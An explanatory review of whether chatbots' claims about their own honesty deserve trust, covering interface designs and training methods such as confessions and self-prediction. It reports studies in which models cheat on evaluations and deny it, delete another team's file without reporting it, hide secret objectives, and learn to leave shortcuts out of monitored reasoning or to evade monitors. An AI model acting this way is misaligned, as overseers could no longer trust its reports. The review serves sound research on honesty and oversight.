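A chatbot answers questions about ethanol and about its own honesty in the same window and the same tone, so users see no sign that the second answer deserves less trust. Designers could present the chatbot's claims about itself in a separate voice, label them, show several answers at once, alter the wording, or replace the claims with measurements of its behavior. Researchers have tried each option in some form, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them changes how far users believe what a chatbot says about itself. Measurements seem the most promising because they give users evidence of how the model behaves, while the other options mostly change how its own words are presented.

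### A separate voice for self-claims

If users treat a chatbot as a single source, presenting its claims about itself in a different voice or panel might lead them to judge those claims separately. The best evidence comes from a simulated smart home, where Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had four, each with its own name and voice. Voice control worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, it failed 40 percent of the time in the living room and never in the other rooms.

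| Average trust, out of 100 | Living room, before and after the failures | Other three rooms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47, then 21 | 46, then 65 |
| Four voices | 45, then 24 | 45, then 42 |

With four voices, trust fell only in the room that failed. With one voice, trust changed in every room, but it rose in the working ones. In the earlier experiments with gauges, by contrast, one bad aid had lowered trust in the good ones. The living room's failures may have made the other rooms look better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that students were still learning how good the working rooms were, since 46 was a very low score for lights that had never failed. Either way, the students with one voice ended up judging those rooms more accurately, so keeping trust separate did not make it accurate. Separate voices also had no statistically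 clear effect on how often students let an assistant do the job.

Weaker cues have been less effective. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which distrust of one drone spread to three others, even though all four differed in color, wing shape and size. In another experiment, feedback on each component's performance reduced the spread but didn't stop it. A gray box around a chatbot's claims about itself might therefore do very little to keep trust in its factual answers from carrying over to those claims.

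It's also unclear whether separate voices would keep trust from spreading, as well as distrust. Every room in the experiment began with a perfect record that students could see, and then one room failed. A chatbot's claims about itself usually have no visible record. To reproduce that situation, researchers would have to hide one room's results while the others performed well, then ask people how much they trusted that room. If it shared a voice with the others, people would probably expect it to work as well as they did. If it had its own voice, people would need some other basis for judging it, such as their opinion of the manufacturer. That might not lower their trust. A voice that speaks only about the system could sound like official documentation and be more convincing than the chatbot.

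Each voice in the smart home also controlled its own lights. If one model writes both the factual answers and the self-claims, a second voice misleads users by suggesting a second source. The second voice is a separate source only if it draws on something other than the model, such as the operator's record of which version is running or a log of past actions. The answer to "Did you run the tests?" would then come from the log, and a user like Jason Lemkin could see whether a rollback was available, regardless of what the assistant told him.

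### Reliability labels

Labels can show users how far to rely on a particular statement, but the evidence so far is about labels on factual answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151 participants. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer had no label, a high or low confidence rating, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

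People who saw a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence label. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount, so the labels had little effect and people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right, after which the type of label no longer made a detectable difference. Trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had a high-confidence label.

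This doesn't show that labels are useless. Each participant saw only one label, and the researchers assigned high and low ratings regardless of whether the answer was right, so nobody could have learned to rely on them. A label that proved accurate over several weeks might have more influence.

People also disagree about what confidence means, which is a harder problem. Some interviewees took "85 percent" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. The confusion would be worse for a claim the model makes about itself. A rating of 85 percent beside "I would never mislead you" could mean an 85 percent chance that the model never misleads anyone, or that it is honest 85 percent of the time.

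A label on a model's claim about its identity, abilities or past actions could be based on documentation and logs. A label on a claim about its conduct could be based on how well the model's claims of that kind have matched its behavior in tests. Neither should be based on the model's own confidence, because that is another self-claim, with the same weakness as Roxanne's fuel gauge. Given what Blandfort and Pawar found, a label on "I wouldn't flatter you" might read, "In tests, models' predictions about their own behavior were usually poor." The developer could write this in advance, since it depends on the type of claim, not the conversation.

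Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, suggests three questions to ask about a claim: what exactly is being claimed, what did the tests measure, and do the two match? If an interface showed a "97 percent reliable" label based on trivia questions next to a claim about honesty, the two would not match, and the label would encourage users to extend their trust in the system's factual answers to what it says about itself.

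Labels could also mislead users if an app labels most statements but misses a self-claim, because users may assume that the unlabeled statement is fine. Software can't find every self-claim by searching for the word "I," because some claims about the system, such as "Nothing you type here leaves this chat," don't contain it.

### Several answers to one question

Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so they can answer the same question differently each time, but users normally see only one answer. Showing several would reveal how much they vary. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tried this with 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students. Each person considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb, and saw a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted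 in matching colors.

The participants' questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, but a study of 19 people could easily miss one. Their interviews are more informative. One person who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about," which is the kind of caution the display was meant to produce. But when the answers agreed, some people took this as proof. One said they wouldn't even check Google, and another inferred that the model must be drawing on a reliable source.

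Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their own puzzle is an example. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Clarissa is therefore the one with an elder brother, but when GPT-4 was asked who has one, eight of the ten answers they print begin by naming Keira. Current models easily solve puzzles like this, but the same thing can happen with any question that a model has learned to answer wrongly.

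Ten answers from one model are much weaker evidence than the accounts of ten independent witnesses, because the answers all come from the same trained probabilities. Repeated answers show how likely the model is to produce an answer, but not whether that answer is true. If a model was trained to output the claim that it never misleads people, all ten answers will probably repeat it, and a user who sees them side by side may find them more convincing than one.

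The display would be more useful where training hasn't fixed a particular answer. For example, the models that Variengien tested couldn't identify their own version, so ten answers to "Which version are you?" would probably differ, and the user would see that none of them should be relied on. Varying the wording and the earlier conversation would reveal more than repeating the question, since models' reports about themselves can change with both.

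### Pronouns, speech and framing

Another approach is to make the chatbot seem less like a person. Apple's design guidelines for Siri advised against personal pronouns. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 2,165 Americans, who put 20 prepared questions to a simulated chatbot. Its replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found." Half the participants only read the replies, and the other half also heard a computer voice read them aloud.

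The pronoun had no overall effect on how human-like, trustworthy or accurate people found the system, but "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, overstates this result by citing the study as evidence that first-person pronouns make chatbots more credible in general.

Speech had a clearer effect. It made the system seem slightly more human-like and its answers more accurate, although people didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared how 1,530 adults from four generations responded to the same variations. Speech again raised perceived accuracy, with no sign that the effect differed between generations, and "I" again had no overall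 effect.

In these experiments, the pronoun only introduced information about other things, but in a self-claim it refers to what the sentence is about. Removing it there could backfire, because "This system never misleads its users" is just as sweeping as "I would never mislead you" and sounds more like a statement from the company. Changing what the sentence asserts would help more. For example, "The company trained this system to avoid misleading users" describes something the company did and can document.

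Designers can also change how people think about chatbots before they use one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 people either no video or a video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. But they trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

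So seeing a model as more like a mind doesn't necessarily make people trust it more on facts, which agrees with what Colombatto and colleagues found about ChatGPT. But it could still make people more likely to believe what the model says about itself. "I would never mislead you" is a commitment only if the speaker can have intentions, and the companion video encouraged people to think that language models can have them. Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they would believe such a claim.

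In a second study, 604 people watched the same videos or none and answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. The videos had no overall effect on how often people gave the same answer as Theta, but they did matter when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent across all groups. When Theta was consistent, people agreed with it 85 percent of the time, and whether it was correct made no reliable difference.

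Presenting chatbots as machines may therefore help people act on flaws they can see, but they can't see a flaw in a statement like "I would never mislead you." Some effects of the videos may also fade with use. People who had watched the companion video credited language models with less reasoning and memory if they had already worked with Theta than if they hadn't. The effect of a message shown only at sign-up might not last long.

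### Measured results in place of the model's word

When someone asks a chatbot whether it is honest or safe, the app could look up test results and show them instead of the model's opinion. This would replace the model's claim about itself with a factual answer that the user could check without asking the model.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows how much cheating an evaluator can miss by relying on a model's own account. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives models simulated hacking tasks with rules about what they may attack. It used an automated monitor to review their attempts and found that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious,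 they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed.

Showing users the model's written reasoning wouldn't solve this problem, because the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. AISI says its monitor may also have missed some attempts to cheat, so the true rates could be higher.

An app could display results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which the security startup Gray Swan reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, it listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space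 in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A user who asked each of these models "Do you cheat?" might get a "no" from all four, even though the highest measured rate is nearly 80 times the lowest.

The app would have to choose a test that matches the user's question. Cheating on a task isn't the same as misleading someone in conversation. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are manipulative design tricks, and both are closer to misleading someone. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent on sycophancy and 30.7 percent on dark patterns, though none of these figures measures honesty in general.

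A low rate can also reassure users more than it should. If a user's tasks resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, and each carried an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance of cheating at least once in 50 tasks would be 1 − 0.992<sup>50</sup>, or about 33 percent.

Users who rely on measured results still have to trust whoever measured them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents users from inspecting them. It also sells evaluations to AI companies. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers those companies findings rigorous enough to cite in their own reports on their models. A user might reasonably want to know about these sales, although they don't make the published rates wrong.

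Results from evaluators with different interests would help. AISI is a public body, and METR is a nonprofit that publishes reviews of companies' own safety evidence. In October 2025, for example, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage. If such organizations test a model separately and agree, that is much better evidence than ten matching answers from the model. But even expert evaluators can have trouble. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model.

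Users also have to trust the company that runs the app. Only the company can confirm that the chatbot uses the model the evaluators tested, and the company's instructions to the model may change how it behaves. The company could also display only the most flattering results. Users can compare the displayed figure with the evaluator's website, but they have no similar way to check a chatbot's claim that it would never mislead them.

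### One reply, rewritten

Suppose a user asks, "Can I trust you not to mislead me?" and the chatbot replies, "Absolutely! I'm always honest, and I would never mislead you. I double-check my answers, and I'll tell you if I'm unsure." If the chatbot ran on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a better reply might be:

> My word isn't good evidence here, because a chatbot that misled people could say the same thing. I can give false answers that sound confident.
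>
> *The app added this paragraph; the model did not write it.* This assistant runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In Gray Swan's tests of AI agents, that model cheated in 18.6 percent of runs. Those tests did not measure how often it misleads people in conversation.
>
> For anything important, it's best to check my answer against an independent source. You can also test me by opening a new conversation, asking me something you already know, and telling me I'm wrong if I get it right.

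The new reply leaves out "always" and "never" because no test could establish them. It drops the claim to double-check answers because the user can't verify that claim. If the app does run such checks, it could show a record of them. The reply also omits the promise to admit uncertainty, because the model would be predicting its own behavior.

The first paragraph still contains a claim about the model, that it can confidently give false answers, but this is well documented for language models in general. The opening sentence gives users a reason to discount reassurances, and they can judge that reason without trusting the chatbot.

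The second paragraph comes from the app because the model might misstate its score or be unable to identify its own version. The note in italics shows the user that the source has changed. The figure appears in the reply because people may not follow a link. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they probably wouldn't check a source if they were in a rush. The last sentence of the app's paragraph states what the figure leaves out. This would matter even more if the figure were low, since a user could easily take a figure like 0.8 percent as proof of honesty.

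In the final paragraph, the model suggests a small behavioral measurement instead of making a promise. The user should run it in a new conversation, because in the current one the model could see its own suggestion and might behave differently. Even if the model stood firm in all ten independent trials, the user could be 95 percent confident only that it gives in less than about 26 percent of the time on questions of that kind.

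This reply could still increase trust for the wrong reason. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees saw low confidence ratings as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open, and a user might also decide that a chatbot this frank must be honest. The app's developer could test this by showing each version to a random half of the users who ask the question, then recording how many in each group check the chatbot's next answer.

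## Can training make self-claims deserve trust?

Training can change a model's claims about itself, whereas an interface can only change how those claims reach the user. Developers might use training to make the claims accurate, or to make the model warn that they are unreliable. In tests, training has made models much better at admitting what they have just done, but it has done little to make predictions such as "I would never mislead you" more reliable. A trained warning is good advice, but it provides almost no information about the particular model that gives it.

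### Training a model on its own record

Without special training, models predict their own behavior poorly, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. To teach this directly, they measured how four models answered yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, then fine-tuned each model on its own results. A typical training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer yes to. The correct answer was the figure measured for that model, such as 83.

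They measured how much more readily each model endorses a statement when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no," a bias people also have. This gap varies from model to model, so general knowledge about AI is little help in predicting it. The table shows how well predictions correlated with behavior in 40 categories the researchers kept out of training.

| Model | Before training | After training, against its new behavior | After training, against its old behavior | How far its behavior moved |
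|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models improved. Two were already fairly good at this, perhaps because a model can predict its answer to a short question more easily than its behavior under pressure.

The last column shows the main difficulty. The same weights produce both the prediction and the behavior, so training a model to describe itself also changes the behavior it is describing. After training, Qwen's predictions fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed most, partly describes the model it used to be, but their figures show this more clearly for Qwen.

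A developer could respond by measuring the changed model, training the original again on the new record, and repeating this until the record stopped changing. The goal would be a model *M* that satisfies

*M* = finetune(*M*<sub>0</sub>, behavior(*M*)),

where *M*<sub>0</sub> is the original model. Gemma barely moved and was nearly there after one round. The researchers ran only one round, so nobody knows whether a model like Llama would settle.

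The gains also transferred poorly. All four models' self-reports about demographic bias improved, but for most of the models, part of the improvement came from their behavior becoming more like that of other models, and so easier to predict from general knowledge. With this effect removed, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose by 0.07 to 0.29. For sycophancy, the correlation rose from +0.06 to +0.29 for DeepSeek, but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma and from zero to −0.24 for Llama. The trained Llama therefore tended to give in slightly more in subjects where it said it was less likely to.

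A different kind of training taught models to predict a feature of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new examples rose from 46 to 74 percent, compared with 43 percent for always guessing the most common answer. But its predictions of how it tends to behave across situations hardly improved, from +0.18 to +0.19, so the skill evidently did not carry over.

Instead of changing the weights, developers could let a model look up its measured record. This raises accuracy somewhat, but Blandfort and Pawar found that a separate model given the same record predicted the first model's behavior better than the first model did (+0.28 against +0.19). The useful information was in the record, so a user could learn as much by reading it directly.

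### Training a model to confess

Training is more promising for reports about what a model has just done, because the evidence is usually still in the conversation. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. A system message prompts the confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

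During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model can admit to cheating without lowering that reward. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. It reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

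Averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved in half the cases and 44 percent if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI reports that nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion about the instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

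The method doesn't require anyone to know whether the model broke a rule. It assumes that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that would convince the judge. OpenAI tested this by training both the main answers and the confessions against a weak judge that the model could fool. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations. Admitting a trick was apparently easier than inventing a defense of it. That may hold for word counts, which can be checked against the text, but fail for a claim such as "I had no other aim," where an honest account and a false one could look the same.

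In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model trained to admit small errors would also admit hidden objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in the system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

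When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained one nearly always admitted it. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of secret objectives the questions revealed with the share of admissions that were true. When it had no secret objective, it falsely confessed at most 1 percent of the time. But it still pursued secret objectives as successfully as before. Questions about harm worked worst, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because earlier training had left the model reluctant to call itself "harmful" or "unsafe," the words that matter most in a claim to be safe.

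This training also taught the model to give wrong factual answers, so that it would have errors to admit. Its factual answers became less reliable on questions like those in training, while its reports about itself became more reliable. A user who chose between the original and retrained versions by their factual accuracy would have trusted the original, whose reports about itself were less reliable.

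In both studies, the model could consult the relevant text. OpenAI's model could reread its answer, and GPT-4.1 had its secret objective in the prompt. A model has no such text to consult when it makes a claim about a tendency it acquired in training or about its future behavior, such as "I would never mislead you."

*Split Personality Training* (2026) offers a way to train a model to report honestly on itself without changing its ordinary behavior. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch on for the report and off for everything else. This should prevent the shifting target in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, but not the narrowness of what their models learned.

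Confessions can be false too. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent of theirs. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer case, in which a control model with no planted flaw confessed in detail to wanting to maximize engagement and collect data. The details depended largely on what the questioner had asked.

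When a fault is rare, false confessions quickly make confessions less reliable. Suppose that one model in 20 has some fault and that every faulty model admits it. If 1 percent of sound models also confess, 84 percent of all confessions are true. If 20 percent of sound models confess, only 21 percent are true.

### What developers tell models to say about themselves

The other approach is to train a model to express doubt about its own claims. Anthropic's constitution goes some way towards this. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude’s Constitution* that the document, which sets out the values and behavior the company intends for its models, directly shapes how Claude behaves. The constitution is openly uncertain about Claude's nature. Fortune (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status." *Is Claude’s genuine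 uncertainty performative?* quotes a passage about reliability, which says that Claude may be less sure than people are that its introspective reports match what is happening inside it. That doubt is reasonable for a model to express, given the mixed results of research on introspection.

It is harder to train Claude to make modest claims about its values, because the constitution describes the values it should have. A model trained on the constitution will tend to name those values when asked, whether or not it acts on them. An online guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, notes a similar problem in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. When Claude assesses its constitution, it uses values that the constitution helped to instill, which Anthropic treats as a known limitation. Anthropic also measured how closely the model's conduct followed the constitution. On a scale from −3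 to +3, the model scored +1.46 for ethics, its best result among the broad categories. That score is better evidence of Claude's values than its own description of them could be.

OpenAI's Model Spec permits a reply that sounds just as modest but withholds information. In its example, a bot named Fred says it isn't sure which model powers it, although its own prompt names the model. The constitution's doubts, by contrast, concern facts that may be unknowable. A user reading the two replies could not tell which one was withholding information.

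Trained modesty is no better than trained reassurance as evidence about a particular model. If a developer trains every model to say "my word isn't good evidence here," reliable and unreliable models will all say it. The statement is still useful because it is true of language models in general. It also does less harm when it is wrong than false reassurance does, because needlessly distrusting a reliable model wastes some time, while a user who believes an unreliable model's reassurance may not check its answers at all.

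A model's statement about itself is informative when it departs from what developers trained the model to say. An unexpected admission deserves attention if the model was trained to reassure, as does an unexpected boast if it was trained to be modest. A specific figure is also more informative than general humility. If a model says "in tests, I gave up correct answers on law 30 percent of the time," it has made a claim that can be wrong about that model in particular, and someone can look it up.

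### Why a rewarded statement stops being evidence

Rewarding a statement tends to destroy its value as evidence, because safe and unsafe models both learn to make it. In an invented example, 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of unsafe ones say "I don't cheat" before any such training. Because a safe model is three times as likely to say it, hearing it should raise a user's confidence that the model is safe from 0.80 to 0.92. The developer notices that users like this answer and rewards it until 99 percent of safe models and 97 percent of unsafe ones give it. Hearing the statement should now leave the user's confidence at about 0.80, even though no model has become less safe.

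A model can earn that reward by giving up cheating or by merely saying that it has. Unless the reward depends on which it does, training favors whichever is easier to learn, and a model can usually learn to change what it says more easily than how it solves problems.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an accident that shows this happening. Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and in this case a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached that reasoning by mistake. To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

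| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61 percent |
| Features of solutions that usually go with shortcuts | Rose by 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

Open talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by more than half, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, when it was probably getting worse. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). Talk of shortcuts stayed about constant in a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

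The penalty applied to mentioning shortcuts as well as taking them, so the model could avoid part of it by no longer mentioning them. Google didn't intend to teach concealment, but the model's written reasoning became less informative. Though written reasoning isn't a self-claim addressed to a user, rewarding such claims would make them less informative for the same reason.

Merely instructing a model to be honest may similarly make its lies harder to find without making them rarer. *Trilemma* (2026) describes AI agents that could get what their task required only by misleading someone, revealing a secret or refusing to explain themselves. Adding a paragraph asking for honesty to the prompt made no clear difference to how many agents told a falsehood (28 with it, 30 without). But only 12 of the 28 acknowledged in their reasoning that the statement was false, compared with 21 of the 30. In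 the main experiment, 18 of 20 agents that had noticed a falsehood argued their doubts away before sending it, and 12 of them ended up treating it as true.

How honestly a model behaves can also depend on what it believes its trainers reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI models trained on documents about how their work would be graded. For some versions, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who demanded honesty. For others, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders demanded that the task be finished. This difference had little effect on the model's willingness to lie at an early stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It had a larger effect at a later stage, both in a coding task and in one where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

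This result bears on confessions, which OpenAI's model learned to make in response to a particular system message. Training rewarded only honesty in responses to that message. The same message is used after training, so it probably still prompts honest reports. An ordinary user who types "Did you cut any corners?" doesn't send that message, and the answer draws on what the model learned about pleasing people.

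### Training what a model says can change what it does

Two groups reported in 2026 that training a model to describe itself in a particular way can change much more than the description, so it may do harm even if developers recognize that the description is poor evidence.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from the viewpoint of someone with one core belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable or lovable. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire on topics the training had not covered, such as how they cope with difficulty and explain what happens to them. Each item offered six replies, one for each belief. Models chose a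 given belief's reply about 17 percent of the time on average before training, and between 31 and 41 percent of the time after being trained on reactions that reflected that belief.

The effect extended to factual answers. Models trained on the reactions of an "incapable" person were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite reactions to say "I don't know" to questions they had answered correctly. Wu and colleagues had predicted this result before testing for it, and it held in all five sets of models they trained. The beliefs also persisted when the researchers gave a model a different role to play.

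Given this result, a developer who tries to train modesty with thousands of self-doubting replies may get a model that also withholds correct answers about chemistry that it could give. Nobody has shown that a narrow disclaimer such as "my word isn't good evidence about my own honesty" has this effect, and Wu and colleagues' reactions expressed much broader self-doubt. Developers still have reason to check factual accuracy, and how often the model declines to answer, after any change to how it describes itself.

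The other study concerns consciousness. Developers commonly train models not to claim feelings, for the good reason that such claims can feed some users' delusions. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked what else this training affects. They altered the internal activations of three small models, without retraining them, to counteract the effects of safety training, and compared the answers.

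| Mind attributed to, out of 10 | Ordinary model | Safety training counteracted | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 4.8 | not asked |
| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Technology | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Other people | 7.0 | 7.6 (no clear change) | not given |

The models also expressed somewhat more belief in God and the supernatural, but their ability to reason about what other people think did not clearly change. Kim and colleagues conclude that training models to deny having minds also makes them attribute less mind to animals. If so, training models on what to say about themselves has also changed their answers about the outside world.

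These ratings don't fully support the title of their paper. The ordinary models gave much lower ratings than people did only for animals. Their rating for technology already matched people's, and counteracting the safety training raised it to nearly twice the human figure. Activating the models' internal pattern for claiming consciousness raised the technology rating to 6.8. The intervention may have made the models more willing to attribute minds to things in general, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer left out the training on consciousness. The ratings do suggest that what a model says about its own mind is closely tied to what it says about other minds.

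### Rewarding reports only when they are true

Developers can instead make the reward for a self-claim depend on whether it is true. They can observe what the model did and reward reports that match. A model then gains nothing from saying "I don't cheat" if it does cheat, so the statement can still count as evidence. How well this works depends on what developers can observe.

| Self-claim | What developers could check it against | What they would miss |
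|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests and they passed" | Logs | Little, if the logs are complete |
| "I followed all your instructions" | Word counts and other automatic checks, with graders for the rest | Violations that graders overlook |
| "I can solve this" | An attempt at the task | Tasks whose results nobody can grade |
| "I rarely give in to pushback" | Measured rates, taken again after training | Situations unlike the tests |
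| "I have no hidden aim" | Aims that researchers planted | Aims that arose by accident |
| "I am safe" | Failures in tests | Everything outside the tests |
| "I enjoy this" | No agreed standard | Whether it is true |

Claims about past actions are the best candidates for this training. Replit could have checked its assistant's claim that no rollback was possible against the state of the database, and a developer could generate thousands of such cases and reward only accurate reports. Claims about dispositions are the next best candidates, but each round of training may change how often a model behaves a given way, as it did for Llama, so developers would have to measure this again before each round.

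Even when every answer can be checked, developers must choose how to weigh different errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained small models to judge whether code had bugs, a task where every verdict can be checked. One model initially flagged 66 percent of the buggy code and passed 80 percent of the correct code. With one balance of rewards, it ended up passing everything. With another, it flagged 93 percent of the buggy code but passed only 45 percent of the correct code. A setting in between was barely better than the starting point, with 74 percent of buggy code flagged and 79 percent of correct code passed. In this model, the rewards mostly changed how readily it gave a warning and did much less to improve its judgment. Rewarding a model for confessions could similarly lead it to admit everything or nothing, depending on the balance of rewards.

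When checking is imperfect, a model may learn to avoid being caught. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays whenever

extra reward from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty.

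If a violation earns 10 extra points and the penalty is 50, the agent gains by breaking the rule unless the monitor catches at least a fifth of violations. Raising the penalty helps, but more training can also teach the agent to evade the monitor. Baum adds that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to respect the rules only during safety training. Such an agent could explain a rule perfectly when asked and then break it during an ordinary task.

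OpenAI's separate reward for confessions removes part of this incentive, because the model loses no reward by admitting a violation. But the judge may still miss a false denial. OpenAI notes that if it knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, it could simply penalize the violation. Confessions are therefore most valuable where violations are hardest to check, but that is also where developers are least able to reward only true confessions.

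Developers who train a model to be honest in cases they can check are hoping that the honesty will carry over to cases they can't. The chatbot user who checks forty factual answers and then believes a reassurance is hoping for something similar. Unlike the user, developers can test whether honesty carries over by building cases where they know the answer. GPT-4.1 passed one such test when it learned to admit wrong answers about school subjects and then also admitted secret objectives. Other results are less consistent. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, researchers planted flaws in 14 models and asked about them in three ways. How often the models confessed varied greatly with the flaw and the wording of the question.

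Such tests are informative only if they are kept separate from training. If a developer rewards a model for passing them, the model can learn to confess only the kinds of flaws that researchers plant. To check whether a model's reports are honest, a developer therefore needs some planted flaws and some questions that are never used to reward the model.
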